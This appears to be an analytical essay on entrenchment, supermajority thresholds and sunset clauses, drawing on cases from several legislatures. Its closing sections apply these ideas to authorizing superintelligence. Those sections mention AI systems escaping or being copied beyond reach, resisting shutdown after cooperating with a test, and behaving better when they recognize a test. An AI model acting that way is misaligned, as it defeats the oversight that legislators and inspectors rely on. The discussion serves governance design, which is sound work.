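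Victoria's parliament is subject to a higher law, but section 6 of that law may not cover the three-fifths rule for lifting the state's fracking ban. Section 6 applies to laws about the constitution, powers or procedure of parliament, and a bill to allow fracking is about gas. Supporters of the rule can argue that the state constitution now limits parliament's power to pass such a bill, so removing that limit is a law about parliament's powers. If that argument is right, a parliament could protect any policy by adding a similar limit. No court has decided the point, and relying on the three-fifths rule to stop a determined majority would be unwise.

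The requirement must also be a real procedure for making laws. In 1980 a South Australian court held that making a law depend on a private company's consent surrendered legislative power and did not set a procedure for legislating. The chief justice added that a special-majority requirement could also be so demanding that it surrendered that power, and that a court might find this more readily if the subject was not a fundamental constitutional one. A law that required a conservation group's consent to build a dam would probably fail this test, and one that required the approval of nine tenths of parliament might fail too.

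Even a rule that courts enforce can fail if the majority can change who sits in the legislature. South Africa's constitution required two thirds of both houses, sitting together, to remove voters of mixed ancestry from the common electoral roll in the Cape. The government tried to remove them by simple majorities, and in 1952 the country's highest court declared the law void. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled it with supporters. It got its two thirds in 1956, and the court accepted the result.

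### The argument for letting legislatures entrench

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the traditional rule against binding future legislatures is a mistake and that legislatures should be free to do so. They use the example of a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A simple majority might get around this by repealing the two-thirds clause first and then the ban. The drafters can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the clause as well.

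Posner and Vermeule find nothing in the United States Constitution that forbids a law binding later legislatures, and they see several uses for one. A government that cannot easily repudiate its debts can borrow more cheaply. Buchanan and Tullock's analysis of decision costs also implies that different subjects may need different voting rules, but Congress can't maintain a special rule for one subject if any later majority can repeal it. Posner and Vermeule add that nobody objects when a legislature sets a date for its own law to expire, although that also changes what its successors must do to get their way.

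Their most interesting argument compares a legal obstacle with a physical one. A majority that wants to keep bicycles out of a park could replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wanted cyclists back would have to pay for new paving, and might decide it wasn't worth the money. They ask why a legislature that may bind its successor with gravel may not also do so with a voting rule.

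A legislature that permits a dam by a single vote binds every later legislature far more tightly than a two-thirds clause would, since no majority can restore a species that the dam has driven extinct. It seems odd to let a bare majority destroy a valley permanently but not let it require a two-thirds vote before the valley can be destroyed. However, if a bare majority could impose that requirement, supporters of the dam could also pass a permit that takes two thirds to withdraw, and so keep the project going while there was still time to save the valley. Posner and Vermeule would allow both laws. Anyone who wants to allow only the law protecting the valley needs a further reason, such as the claim that wrongly approving a dam is worse than wrongly refusing one.

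Critics have also asked who would make the later legislature obey. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule's argument is incoherent unless it settles whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. They deliberately leave that question open and say only that the later legislature would be acting illegally. This position may be consistent, but it is of little practical use to opponents of an irreversible project such as a dam.

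Doran (2018) argues in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* that the dispute is largely pointless in the United States. The Constitution lets each chamber of Congress determine its own rules, so in his view a Congress that ignored an earlier two-thirds clause would be validating its own decision. Congress can still make change harder without preventing it, which he calls soft entrenchment. In 2011, for example, it set ten years of spending caps, with automatic cuts to enforce them. Later Congresses had to relax the caps openly, but majorities were willing to do so in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

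A policy can also last because repealing it would be politically damaging. Levinson and Sachs, in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), call this functional entrenchment. For example, millions of American voters receive Social Security pensions, so politicians rarely try to cut these pensions, although a simple majority could. A protected valley is less likely to have this kind of defense, because its wildlife can't vote and people who benefit from the habitat may hardly notice the benefit.

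### The Senate and its sixty votes

Posner and Vermeule's main example of successful entrenchment was the United States Senate. To end debate, its written rules require 60 votes on most matters and two thirds of those voting on a change to the rules. Another rule keeps these rules in force from one Congress to the next. When Posner and Vermeule wrote in 2002, later Senates had obeyed them.

In November 2013 Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, asserted that a simple majority of the Senate could end debate on most nominations. The presiding officer rejected this under the written rule. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which can overturn such a ruling by simple majority and did so by 52 votes to 48. The new interpretation became a binding precedent, although the text of the rule stayed the same. The precedent excluded Supreme Court nominations until April 2017, when Republicans used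 the same method to include them, again by 52 votes to 48.

The 60-vote requirement still applies to most bills because enough senators in each majority have wanted to keep it. In January 2022 two Democrats joined the Republicans to defeat an exception for a voting rights bill. A rule like this can restrain a majority for decades, but only while some of its members support the rule.

Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) warns against treating chamber rules exactly like statutes, since such rules are meant to limit what a legislature can do at a given moment. It describes a lawsuit against the filibuster in which a federal judge found no standards for reviewing the Senate's rules on debate. For the same reason, courts are unlikely to save a 60-vote rule that a majority has decided to ignore. The House of Representatives is more openly majoritarian. *AUC on Filibuster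 Chapter 9* (2025) explains that the House adopts its rules afresh by simple majority every two years, including those that keep bills from reaching a vote. A House rule adopted in 1995 required a three-fifths vote to raise income tax rates, but the House repeatedly waived it by simple majority.

### Adopting a rule by the majority it demands

If 51 members of a 100-member chamber can pass a law that takes 67 votes to repeal, they can protect their preferences even after their opponents gain a majority of the same size. To prevent this, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, propose a presumption that entrenchment is undesirable unless the measure passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. Entrenchment makes mistakes last longer, and in their view only the higher quality of laws that win a supermajority can make up for that danger.

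Sweden's new amendment rule passes the test. The reform won 236 votes before the election and 284 after it, and the rule will require only 233. The reform also met the new time limits. The law did not yet require the larger majority or the time limits, so the reform would have been just as valid if it had passed by 175 votes to 174. The new rule also protects every older provision of the four fundamental laws, including any that an earlier Riksdag adopted by a smaller majority. Protecting those provisions is less of a problem in Sweden than it would be elsewhere because the parties usually seek broad agreement.

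The principle is harder to apply to a dam. Suppose that 51 members want to ban dams in a valley and to require 67 votes to lift the ban. They could justify the unequal rule by saying that a wrongly approved dam is permanent, while a later legislature can reconsider a ban. But the 67-vote requirement makes reconsidering harder. If the ban is a mistake and the valley keeps flooding, 34 members can keep the ban in place for decades, and the harm from wrongly refusing a dam is then much greater than the harm from waiting a year.

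Under Rappaport and McGinnis's test, the 51 could still pass an ordinary ban but would need 16 more votes to entrench it. That is a fair requirement for binding other people. However, the valley would get the least protection when the legislature is most divided, which may be when the need is greatest.

### New Zealand's 60 percent

New Zealand's parliamentary rules already included a version of this principle. Standing Order 270 requires a proposal to entrench a law to pass by the same majority it would impose on later parliaments. In 2022 the government followed this rule but still had to abandon the entrenchment it had proposed.

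New Zealand had entrenched only six legal provisions, all on elections, such as the voting age and the length of a parliamentary term. Changing them takes the votes of 75 percent of the members of parliament or a majority in a referendum. Parliament adopted this protection unanimously in 1956. In 2022 the Labour government was moving water services into four large public bodies, and critics feared that a later government would privatize them. According to Oakley, the cabinet agreed in April to entrench public ownership with a 75 percent threshold, but it couldn't get the other parties' support and dropped the idea in May.

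The Green Party revived it at a lower threshold. On November 22, while parliament was considering the bill under urgency, the Green member Eugenie Sage proposed that repealing the ownership clause should require the votes of 60 percent of all members or a referendum. That meant 72 of the 120 members. Labour and the Greens had 74 votes, and the amendment passed by 74 to 43.

Eight constitutional lawyers published an open letter in protest. The NZ Herald reported that they understood the worry about privatization but objected to the lack of debate and to the precedent. Ministers soon called the clause a mistake, and on December 6 parliament removed it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens opposed. Sage replied that the amendment had passed by the same majority it would require, as the rules demanded (RNZ (2022)).

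Because she was right about the rule, the case is a problem for the principle. A majority that may choose any threshold can choose one that it just meets. Labour alone had 64 seats, enough to entrench a law at 53 percent, and a later government with 62 seats could not then have repealed it. A fixed threshold well above what governments normally win prevents this. Oakley argues that New Zealand now has a convention that sets the threshold at 75 percent, and another that limits entrenchment to laws that uphold representative democracy. The second convention would also rule out special protection for a valley, even though a later government can't restore an extinct species the way it can buy back a water company.

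The entrenchment clause in the *Water Services Entities Bill* (New Zealand House of Representatives, 2022) might not have worked, because it protected the ownership clause but not itself. A simple majority could have tried to repeal the entrenchment clause first and then the ownership clause. The 1956 law has the same gap, which its drafters left to avoid a court case over whether parliament can bind itself. But in 2018 the government's lawyer conceded that an act passed in breach of the 75 percent rule would have no effect, and the Supreme Court said that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability", though it did not decide the question.

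Under rules parliament adopted in 2023, a select committee must first hear public submissions on any entrenchment proposal and report on it, and members can no longer consider one under urgency.

### Smaller changes and all-or-nothing permissions

Entrenchment also affects the content of the changes that pass, because the more votes a change requires, the more it has to please people who are nearly satisfied with the existing law. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017), by the law professor Michael Gilbert, gives the example of three legislators who can change a tax rate of 1 percent and would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. By majority vote they can raise it to 10 percent, since two of them prefer that to 1. If the vote must be unanimous, they need the first legislator, who will accept only a rate closer to 2 percent than the present one, so they cannot raise it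 to 3 percent or more.

Gilbert admits this is hard to test, because legislatures rarely vote on proposals that are sure to fail. His best evidence comes from American ballots with two conflicting measures, where the measure closer to existing law won more votes in 24 of 37 cases. This support is modest, since 37 coin tosses would produce 24 or more heads about one time in twenty. Gilbert also assumes in his model that members decide one issue at a time, and he notes that bargaining across several issues can produce much larger changes.

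A higher threshold can only block a yes-or-no permission or let it through, because the permission has no smaller version, although the sponsor can often create one. Suppose there is no dam yet, and three members would ideally build one 20, 60 and 100 meters high, respectively. Of any two heights, each member prefers the one closer to their ideal.

| Proposal | Member who prefers 20 m | Member who prefers 60 m | Member who prefers 100 m | Majority rule | Unanimity |
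|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m dam | No | Yes | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| 35 m dam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |

A unanimity rule blocks the large dam but allows the small one. This does some good if the damage grows steadily with the dam's height. But if the water covers the species' only habitat at 30 meters, the rule saves nothing, because the small dam is just as irreversible as the large one, even though it takes only a small change in the law.

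Small steps can also add up to an irreversible change. A 25-meter dam would leave the habitat dry, and all three members would vote for it. If they later preferred somewhat higher dams, they could agree to raise it by 10 meters, which would flood the habitat. A special-majority rule for irreversible permissions therefore has to apply to the step that crosses the physical limit, however small the change in the law. The legislature also needs to know where that limit is before it votes on the first dam.

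## Sunset and reauthorization clauses

A legislature that can't tell in advance where a physical limit lies may prefer to use a sunset clause to permit something for a few years and then decide again. If it refuses to reauthorize the permission, the underlying prohibition returns. A sunset clause can also apply to a prohibition, in which case refusing reauthorization leaves people free to act unless another law stops them.

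The twenty-year charter of the first US national bank expired in 1811, after the Senate split 17 to 17 on renewal and the vice president voted no. The bank closed. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend a ten-year federal ban on making and selling many semi-automatic weapons, but the extension was an amendment to a bill that then failed. The ban expired that September, and shops could sell the weapons again.

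The next table shows how the default changes in a chamber of 100 where authorizing a dam takes 67 votes and other decisions take 51.

| What the legislature has passed | Result if nobody acts | Votes needed to change that result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission with no end date | The dam stays legal | 51 to withdraw permission |
| Permission with a sunset | The dam becomes illegal | 67 to renew permission |
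| Prohibition with no end date | The dam stays illegal | 67 to authorize it |
| Prohibition with a sunset | The dam becomes legal | 51 to renew the ban |

Suppose a 100-member legislature requires 67 votes to permit a dam. If the permission has a sunset clause, 34 members can stop the dam by refusing to renew the permission, instead of the 51 otherwise needed. If the ban has a sunset clause, 50 members can make the dam legal without 67 votes by refusing to renew the ban. A legislature that wants to require a special majority for an irreversible act should therefore avoid putting an end date on the ban.

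### The case for temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen gave the fullest defense of temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He defines them as statutes with a clause that ends legal authority on a specified date, and notes that they take up a significant part of Congress's work. His two main arguments for them concern learning and inertia.

One argument for sunset clauses is that a legislature facing a new problem has to guess, and a second vote lets it use what it has learned since the first. This resembles the option value of waiting, except that the legislature learns by acting.

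The earlier dam example shows when a trial is worthwhile. Building at once was worth 40, and waiting for a conclusive study of the fishery was worth 81. Suppose a temporary test dam costs 5 and is just as conclusive. If the test does no permanent harm, it is worth 81 − 5 = 76. But there is a 10 percent chance that the fishery is vulnerable, and the test may then destroy it, with probability *q*, for a loss of 500. The value of the trial is then

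76 − 0.1 × *q* × 500 = 76 − 50*q*.

The trial is better than building at once only if *q* is below 0.72. If the trial always destroys a vulnerable fishery, it is worth only 26, because it delays the project and the legislature learns the answer too late to use it.

Gersen also argues that temporary laws shift the work from a law's opponents to its supporters. Repealing a permanent law takes committee time, a majority in each chamber and usually the president's signature, so a poor law may survive because its opponents never complete these steps. Supporters of a temporary law must complete the same steps to keep it. Gersen thinks this is most useful when legislators respond to a newly recognized risk, since they know little at first and may overreact.

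### Three objections

Critics say renewal becomes routine. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise. For example, the US Congress created a research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it sixteen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies and their advisers knew the credit would probably return, and members of Congress had little reason to study it again each time.

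Repeated votes also mean repeated lobbying. A company whose permission lasts three years must win over legislators every three years, and legislators who want its donations have a reason to keep the term short. How much this matters for an irreversible project depends on which side needs the renewal. If the permission for a dam expires, its owner has to win every renewal and opponents need to win only once, while opponents have to win every renewal if a ban on the dam expires.

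The most serious objection is that people come to rely on whatever the legislature has temporarily allowed. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, Eyal-Cohen (2021) studied a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in size and scope until it was very hard to repeal. A temporary law had created the inertia that sunset clauses are meant to overcome. The same could happen with a dam on a ten-year permit once factories buy its electricity and families move onto the former flood plain.

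### What happened to laws with end dates

Under state sunset laws, a government agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first of these laws in 1976, and 35 other US states followed by 1981. By 1990, a dozen of the 36 had repealed their laws or stopped using them, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Sunset reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies.

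A recent study is more favorable. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes an analysis of American states that he published with T. Jones in 2025. They compared sunsets on whole agencies with sunsets on individual regulations. Agency sunsets were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied considerably between states. Regulatory sunsets brought benefits only where legislators actually reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Quandt concludes that the threat of expiry must be credible and that legislators must actively choose renewal.

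Quandt works for a free-market think tank, and the study measures economic performance, which may improve when a needless licensing board closes, not whether legislators withdraw dangerous permissions. But the condition about credibility probably applies to those permissions too, and federal spending shows what happens when it isn't met. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office counted 491 expired authorizations for programs that still received $516 billion that year. The one for veterans' health care had expired in 1998. Congress funds programs through separate laws, so a program doesn't close when its authorization expires.

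The Patriot Act is one example of what happens to temporary surveillance powers. The act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set end dates for sixteen provisions. In 2006, Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can still affect people's behavior after it expires, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. This could help after a temporary ban if engineers keep the careful habits they learned, but it is more likely to be a problem after a temporary permission, because the skills and equipment for building dams remain.

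### Section 702: an expired power still in use

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. A special court approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than issuing a separate order for each target. The program also collects messages between targets and Americans, and the main dispute is whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) should need a warrant to search for those messages.

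Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and set a new one at every renewal. It has usually changed the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal required FBI staff to get approval before most searches for Americans and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But it also widened the power by adding drug trafficking to its purposes and making more kinds of companies subject to it. A renewal vote gives leverage to people who want a stronger power as well as to its critics.

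*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The expiry date probably contributed to the decline, because the FBI knew that its record would come up at the next renewal. It was not the only cause, since the 2024 act partly wrote into law procedures that the FBI had already adopted.

The renewal failed in 2026, and the law expired on June 12. Congress had moved the end date from April 20 to June 12 but could not agree on a later one. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*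 (2026).

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired because a transition clause keeps any existing order in force until its own expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, dates the court's latest approval to March 17, 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting for about nine months after the law's expiry. Once the order runs out, they will generally need a court order for each target, so the default is a stricter procedure rather than a complete stop.

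In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Some members wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. By November 18 the negotiators had not decided.

The government has said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The June vote is weak evidence that legislators would let such an important power expire if refusal had immediate consequences, because members who voted no knew that nothing would stop for months. Before the lapse, the Senate's intelligence and judiciary chairs had also asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

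A transition clause like this could make the sunset clause ineffective for an irreversible activity. If a dam's construction permit expired in June but work already approved could continue until March, the builders might finish the dam after the permit expired.

### Switzerland's ban on genetically modified crops

In November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has since extended it from 2010 to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and, most recently, the end of 2030, by which time it will have lasted twenty-five years.

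Scientists could keep learning during the ban because it covered commercial growing but left them free to run approved field trials. Parliament chose 2013 as the second end date partly so that a national research program could report first. Parliament still extended the ban after the researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no harm to health or the environment that came specifically from genetic modification. The researchers did, however, expect only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers.

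Members may have ignored the evidence or had reasons it did not address. Many Swiss consumers didn't want these crops, and farmers could sell their produce as free of them. A legislature that hopes to learn from a temporary measure should say in the original law which findings would justify ending it. Otherwise each side can decide afterward that the research addressed the wrong question.

The Swiss case also shows that an expiring ban need not be reckless. The ban forbids officials to license the crops. If it lapsed, growers would still need a license under the country's gene technology law. Officials would then decide case by case, which is much safer than letting a ban expire with no other law in place.

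### Finland's border law: five sixths at every renewal

Finland's Border Security Act of July 2024 combines an end date with a very high voting threshold. It lets the government restrict asylum applications in parts of the border area if a foreign state uses migrants to put pressure on the country. Border guards can then turn people away. Because the act departs from constitutional rights, it had to pass as an exception law under the urgent procedure, which requires the support of five sixths of those voting.

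The act first passed by 167 votes to 31, two more than the 165 needed for a five-sixths majority. It was to last one year. Parliament extended it in 2025 to the end of 2026, and on November 18, 2026, extended it again to the end of 2028. The latest extension needed 158 votes. It passed by 170 to 19 with ten members absent, according to Demokraatti's *Rajalaki sai jatkoa* (2026).

Six of the ten absent members belonged to the Greens and the Left Alliance, the two parties that opposed the extension. Their absence lowered the number of yes votes required, but if all six had voted no, the law would have needed 163 yes votes and still passed.

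So far, the threshold has not prevented routine renewal. Each renewal has kept the wording and lengthened the term, from one year to about a year and a half and then to two. The next parliamentary election is due in April 2027, and the law will remain in force for the new parliament's first twenty months unless that parliament repeals it. Repeal would take only a simple majority, because Finland's special procedure applies only to adopting an exception law.

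Teige reports in *Parliament Extends Finland's Asylum Turnback Law* (2026) that the government has never used the power. Members therefore had no experience of its effects to assess. According to Xinhua's *Finland to extend border security law, keep land crossings with Russia closed* (2026), the interior ministry gave as its reasons that the risk remained high and the situation could deteriorate quickly. The ministry also said that closing the border crossings, which the government had done under a separate power, had so far been enough.

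That is a reasonable argument for keeping a power in reserve, but it would apply equally well in 2028 or 2038. Supporters could cite trouble at the border as evidence that Finland needs the law, and if the border were quiet they could still say the danger might return. A renewal vote can correct a mistake only if some possible evidence would count against renewal.

### Sweden's crisis powers: withdrawal at any time

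A legislature can also keep the right to withdraw a permission at any time. On November 11, 2026, the Riksdag gave final approval to a constitutional amendment that does this for crisis powers, effective January 1, 2027. The Riksdag's *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap (vilande grundlagsförslag m.m.)* (2026) dates the first vote to December 3, 2025, before the general election.

In a serious peacetime crisis, the Riksdag will be able to let the government issue rules on subjects that normally require an act of parliament. The government's bill, *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (Regeringen, 2025), sets out these majorities and time limits:

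| Decision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The Riksdag grants the powers | Three quarters of those voting |
| The government takes the powers itself because it obviously can't wait | The Riksdag must approve as soon as possible, by three quarters of those voting |
| The government issues an urgent rule without any authority in a statute | The rule lasts at most three months. It lapses earlier unless the government submits it within a week and three quarters of those voting approve it within a further month |
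| The Riksdag withdraws the powers | More than half of those voting |
| The government gives up the powers | Its own decision |

Three quarters is 262 votes if all 349 members take part. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution confirms in its report on the first vote that there is no minimum attendance. If only 200 members voted, 150 votes would be enough. Any ten members can propose withdrawal at any time, so the majority cannot keep the question off the agenda.

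The powers have no end date, so once support has fallen, withdrawal is a weaker check than expiry would be. The next table compares withdrawal with expiry, assuming that all members vote and that renewing an expiring power would also take a three-quarters majority.

| Members who want the powers to continue | Powers the Riksdag can withdraw | Powers that expire |
|---|---|---|
| 262 or more | Continue | Continue |
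| 175 to 261 | Continue | End on the expiry date |
| 174 or fewer | End as soon as the others vote to withdraw them | End on the expiry date |

The most important case is the middle row, where 180 members still support the powers. The Riksdag could not grant the powers again with 180 votes, but the 169 opponents cannot withdraw them. The think tank Timbro wanted a minority to be able to withdraw the powers. The government replied that a minority can already reject its urgent rules, since each needs a three-quarters majority. This reply does not cover rules the government issues under an ordinary statute.

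A legislature can repeal a law at any time, while an expiry date may be two years away when the danger appears. Repeal and expiry work well together, as in Finland, where the border law expires unless a five-sixths majority extends it and a simple majority can repeal it sooner.

The human rights group Civil Rights Defenders also pointed out a gap that would matter for any permission: the government can take the powers again after the Riksdag withdraws them. The government can likewise reissue a rule that the Riksdag has just rejected. It defends this by saying that a crisis can change quickly. It says that it should not repeat a rejected measure if circumstances are essentially the same, but no fixed waiting period enforces that.

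An urgent rule can also be in force for about five weeks before the Riksdag votes. That is long enough to fill a small reservoir, though a price control does little permanent damage in the same time. Green members led by Jan Riise moved to delete the power to issue such rules, in *med anledning av prop. 2024/25:155 Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (Riise), and warned that some European states had used peacetime crises as an excuse to restrict rights.

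### What expiry can do about superintelligence

A sunset clause is useful only if people can still stop the activity when the clause takes effect. Ending the legal permission for a superintelligent system will not bring it back under control once it has escaped or someone has copied it beyond the authorities' reach.

| What the permission covers | What expiry can stop | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
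| The next training run | A developer starting or finishing a more capable model | After the finished model has escaped or leaked |
| Use of large computing facilities | Data centers supplying the power to train or run the system | When the system can run on hardware elsewhere |
| Continued operation | The developer running an existing system | When shutdown no longer works |

Training is the easiest of these to stop. A large run needs thousands of specialized chips in known buildings for weeks or months, so inspectors can check that it has ended. But under a transition clause like the one in Section 702, a developer could start training the day before the permission expired and, months later, finish the most dangerous model yet. The permission should end for existing runs as well as new ones. Legislators should write this limit into it from the start, so that a developer that has spent billions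 can't claim, as the power company in Maine did, that it relied on a permit with no such limit.

How soon the permission should expire depends on how long shutdown is likely to keep working. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the system escapes or someone copies it beyond reach. The table gives the probability that shutdown is still possible when the renewal vote is held.

| Yearly chance of losing the ability to stop the system | Vote after 1 year | Vote after 2 years | Vote after 5 years |
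|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% |

Nobody knows the real figure, and it would probably rise as systems became more capable. More frequent votes let legislators act sooner on a warning, but they don't make the system any safer between votes. If escape comes without warning, only the first authorization vote matters.

### Conditions for a real renewal vote

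The system must still be stoppable on the day of the vote. A developer's assurance isn't enough, because the developer wants the renewal. An independent body could require a complete shutdown shortly before the vote and check that no copies are running elsewhere. This would give good evidence about a system that doesn't resist shutdown, but weaker evidence about one that could cooperate with the test and resist later. If inspectors can't account for every copy, they should report that the condition hasn't been met.

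The legislature also needs evidence that it did not have at the previous vote. The original law should name the tests, who will run them and which results would count against renewal, so that members do not have to rely on the kind of open-ended case that Finland's ministry made. A permission should cover a particular system and lapse if the developer substantially changes it, since last year's results may not apply to a more capable version. Test results are also limited because a system that can recognize a test may behave better in it than in use.

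If the renewal vote fails or never takes place, operation has to stop. The law should rule out automatic extensions and keep renewal separate from any bill that members feel they have to pass. Before the expiry date, it should name the people who will turn off the computers and give them the authority to do so. It should also prevent the government or the developer from asking for the same permission again the next week without new evidence.

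The hardest condition is to avoid depending on the system. Approval is the better choice only when the chance that it is a mistake is below *R*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the loss from wrongly approving and *R* the loss from wrongly refusing. If *A* is 99 and *R* is 1 at the first vote, when nobody uses the system, that limit is 1 percent. Five years later, hospitals, banks and power companies run on it, and switching it off would do enough damage to raise *R* to 33. The limit is now 33/132, or 25 percent. A 10 percent chance of a mistake would have justified refusal at the first vote but no longer does, even though the system is no safer and the members are judging correctly.

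Legislators can try to keep *R* low by barring the system from essential services, requiring those services to maintain a substitute, and holding regular shutdowns so that everyone knows they can manage without it. Each measure gives up some of the benefits that led legislators to permit the system. These measures also do nothing about foreign rivals. If another country has its own system, stopping at home may mean falling behind, which raises *R* just as dependence does.

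A legislature that can't meet these conditions can still write an expiry date into the law, but it should require as much evidence and as large a majority for the first authorization as it would for a permanent one.

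## Which rules suit a superintelligence authorization

A dam stays where it is while a legislature deliberates. AI models can improve in the meantime, and the companies that build them can work in other countries. It therefore makes sense to ask five questions about any rule for permitting superintelligence:

1. Does it make wrongful approval less likely?
2. Does it add a judgment that is independent of those already made?
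3. Can it work at the speed at which AI changes?
4. Is it hard to evade?
5. Does it still help if rival countries don't wait?

Two organizations have proposed voting rules for decisions of this kind. One wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence, and the other wants an international project that would eventually build it.

### A treaty with a strict rule and a loose one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and create an international agency to enforce the ban. The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

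The council could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars by a two-thirds vote, if the agency's director-general considered them safe. That would take ten votes, so six members could block an exception. None of the five permanent members would have a veto, and all five together would be one vote short of blocking.

Raising the limit for everyone could be easier than granting one exception. If the council can't reach consensus on a new limit within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough. Only the director-general can propose the change, which gives some protection because appointing a director-general takes a two-thirds vote. Changing the purpose of a treaty article also requires a full amendment, so members could object that a limit high enough to permit superintelligence does this, but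 under the draft, disputes go to the same council.

The director-general could also act alone to change the limit for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk. The draft doesn't require such a change to lower the limit, and some training runs take less than thirty days. A safer rule would let a simple majority lower the limit but require ten votes to raise it.

Permitting superintelligence itself would take an amendment, because the treaty's first article prohibits it. Every party would have to accept the amendment, although silence would count as acceptance if the council had recommended it and 90 days passed without an objection. If as many countries joined as have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, any one of 191 governments could block the amendment or demand something in return for its consent. The treaty would have no end date, so the ban could not lapse. The parties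 would review the treaty every three years but would not have to vote on renewing it.

A country that failed to get unanimous consent could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still use force to stop it from building superintelligence. These conditions would discourage a country from leaving to bypass the vote, but only if other governments would attack a nuclear power that had left, which is doubtful.

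*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, also proposes a version with a much smaller council. It would start with only the United States and China, because a small group can change the rules faster. A majority of two members is both of them, so each country would have a veto under majority rule, and no other country would have a vote at first.

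### Forethought's weighted votes

Forethought is an organization that researches how to prepare for advanced AI. Its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, outlines a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. Each country's votes would depend on its ownership share.

| Owner | Share |
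|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy or publish a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members.

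The United States could therefore block any decision. The other founders have too few votes to block one by weight, but any four of them could do so under the founders' condition. The owners outside the founding group together have 33 percent of the votes, just short of the third needed to block.

The weights change if companies buy shares, because companies get no vote. The next table assumes that all other shares carry votes and that the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares.

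| Share bought by companies | Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 52.0% |
| 12% | 88% | 59.1% |
| 23% | 77% | 67.5% |

In the last row, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself, and only the founders' condition prevents it from acting alone. The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits that condition, perhaps by oversight, so under that draft one country could deploy the model and amend the treaty alone. Requiring two thirds of all shares, including those without votes, would prevent this.

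A bigger problem is that the voting governments would also be investors. They would share the profits in proportion to their investment, so the governments judging whether a model was safe to deploy would earn money by approving it. Their agreement would be weaker evidence of safety than the agreement of people with nothing to gain.

Forethought also suggests enforcing the vote by technical means. If this proved feasible, the project would encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part of it, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. A later majority can repeal or ignore a voting rule, but five founders could not unlock the model. The protection would end once six had agreed and someone had copied the unlocked model.

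The arrangement is temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that people will design better institutions after more thought and with AGI's help. It also warns that the first project to build AGI might soon become powerful enough to act as a world government. The other members could then be negotiating permanent rules years after losing their bargaining power. A deadline before AGI would give them more leverage. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members fail to agree.

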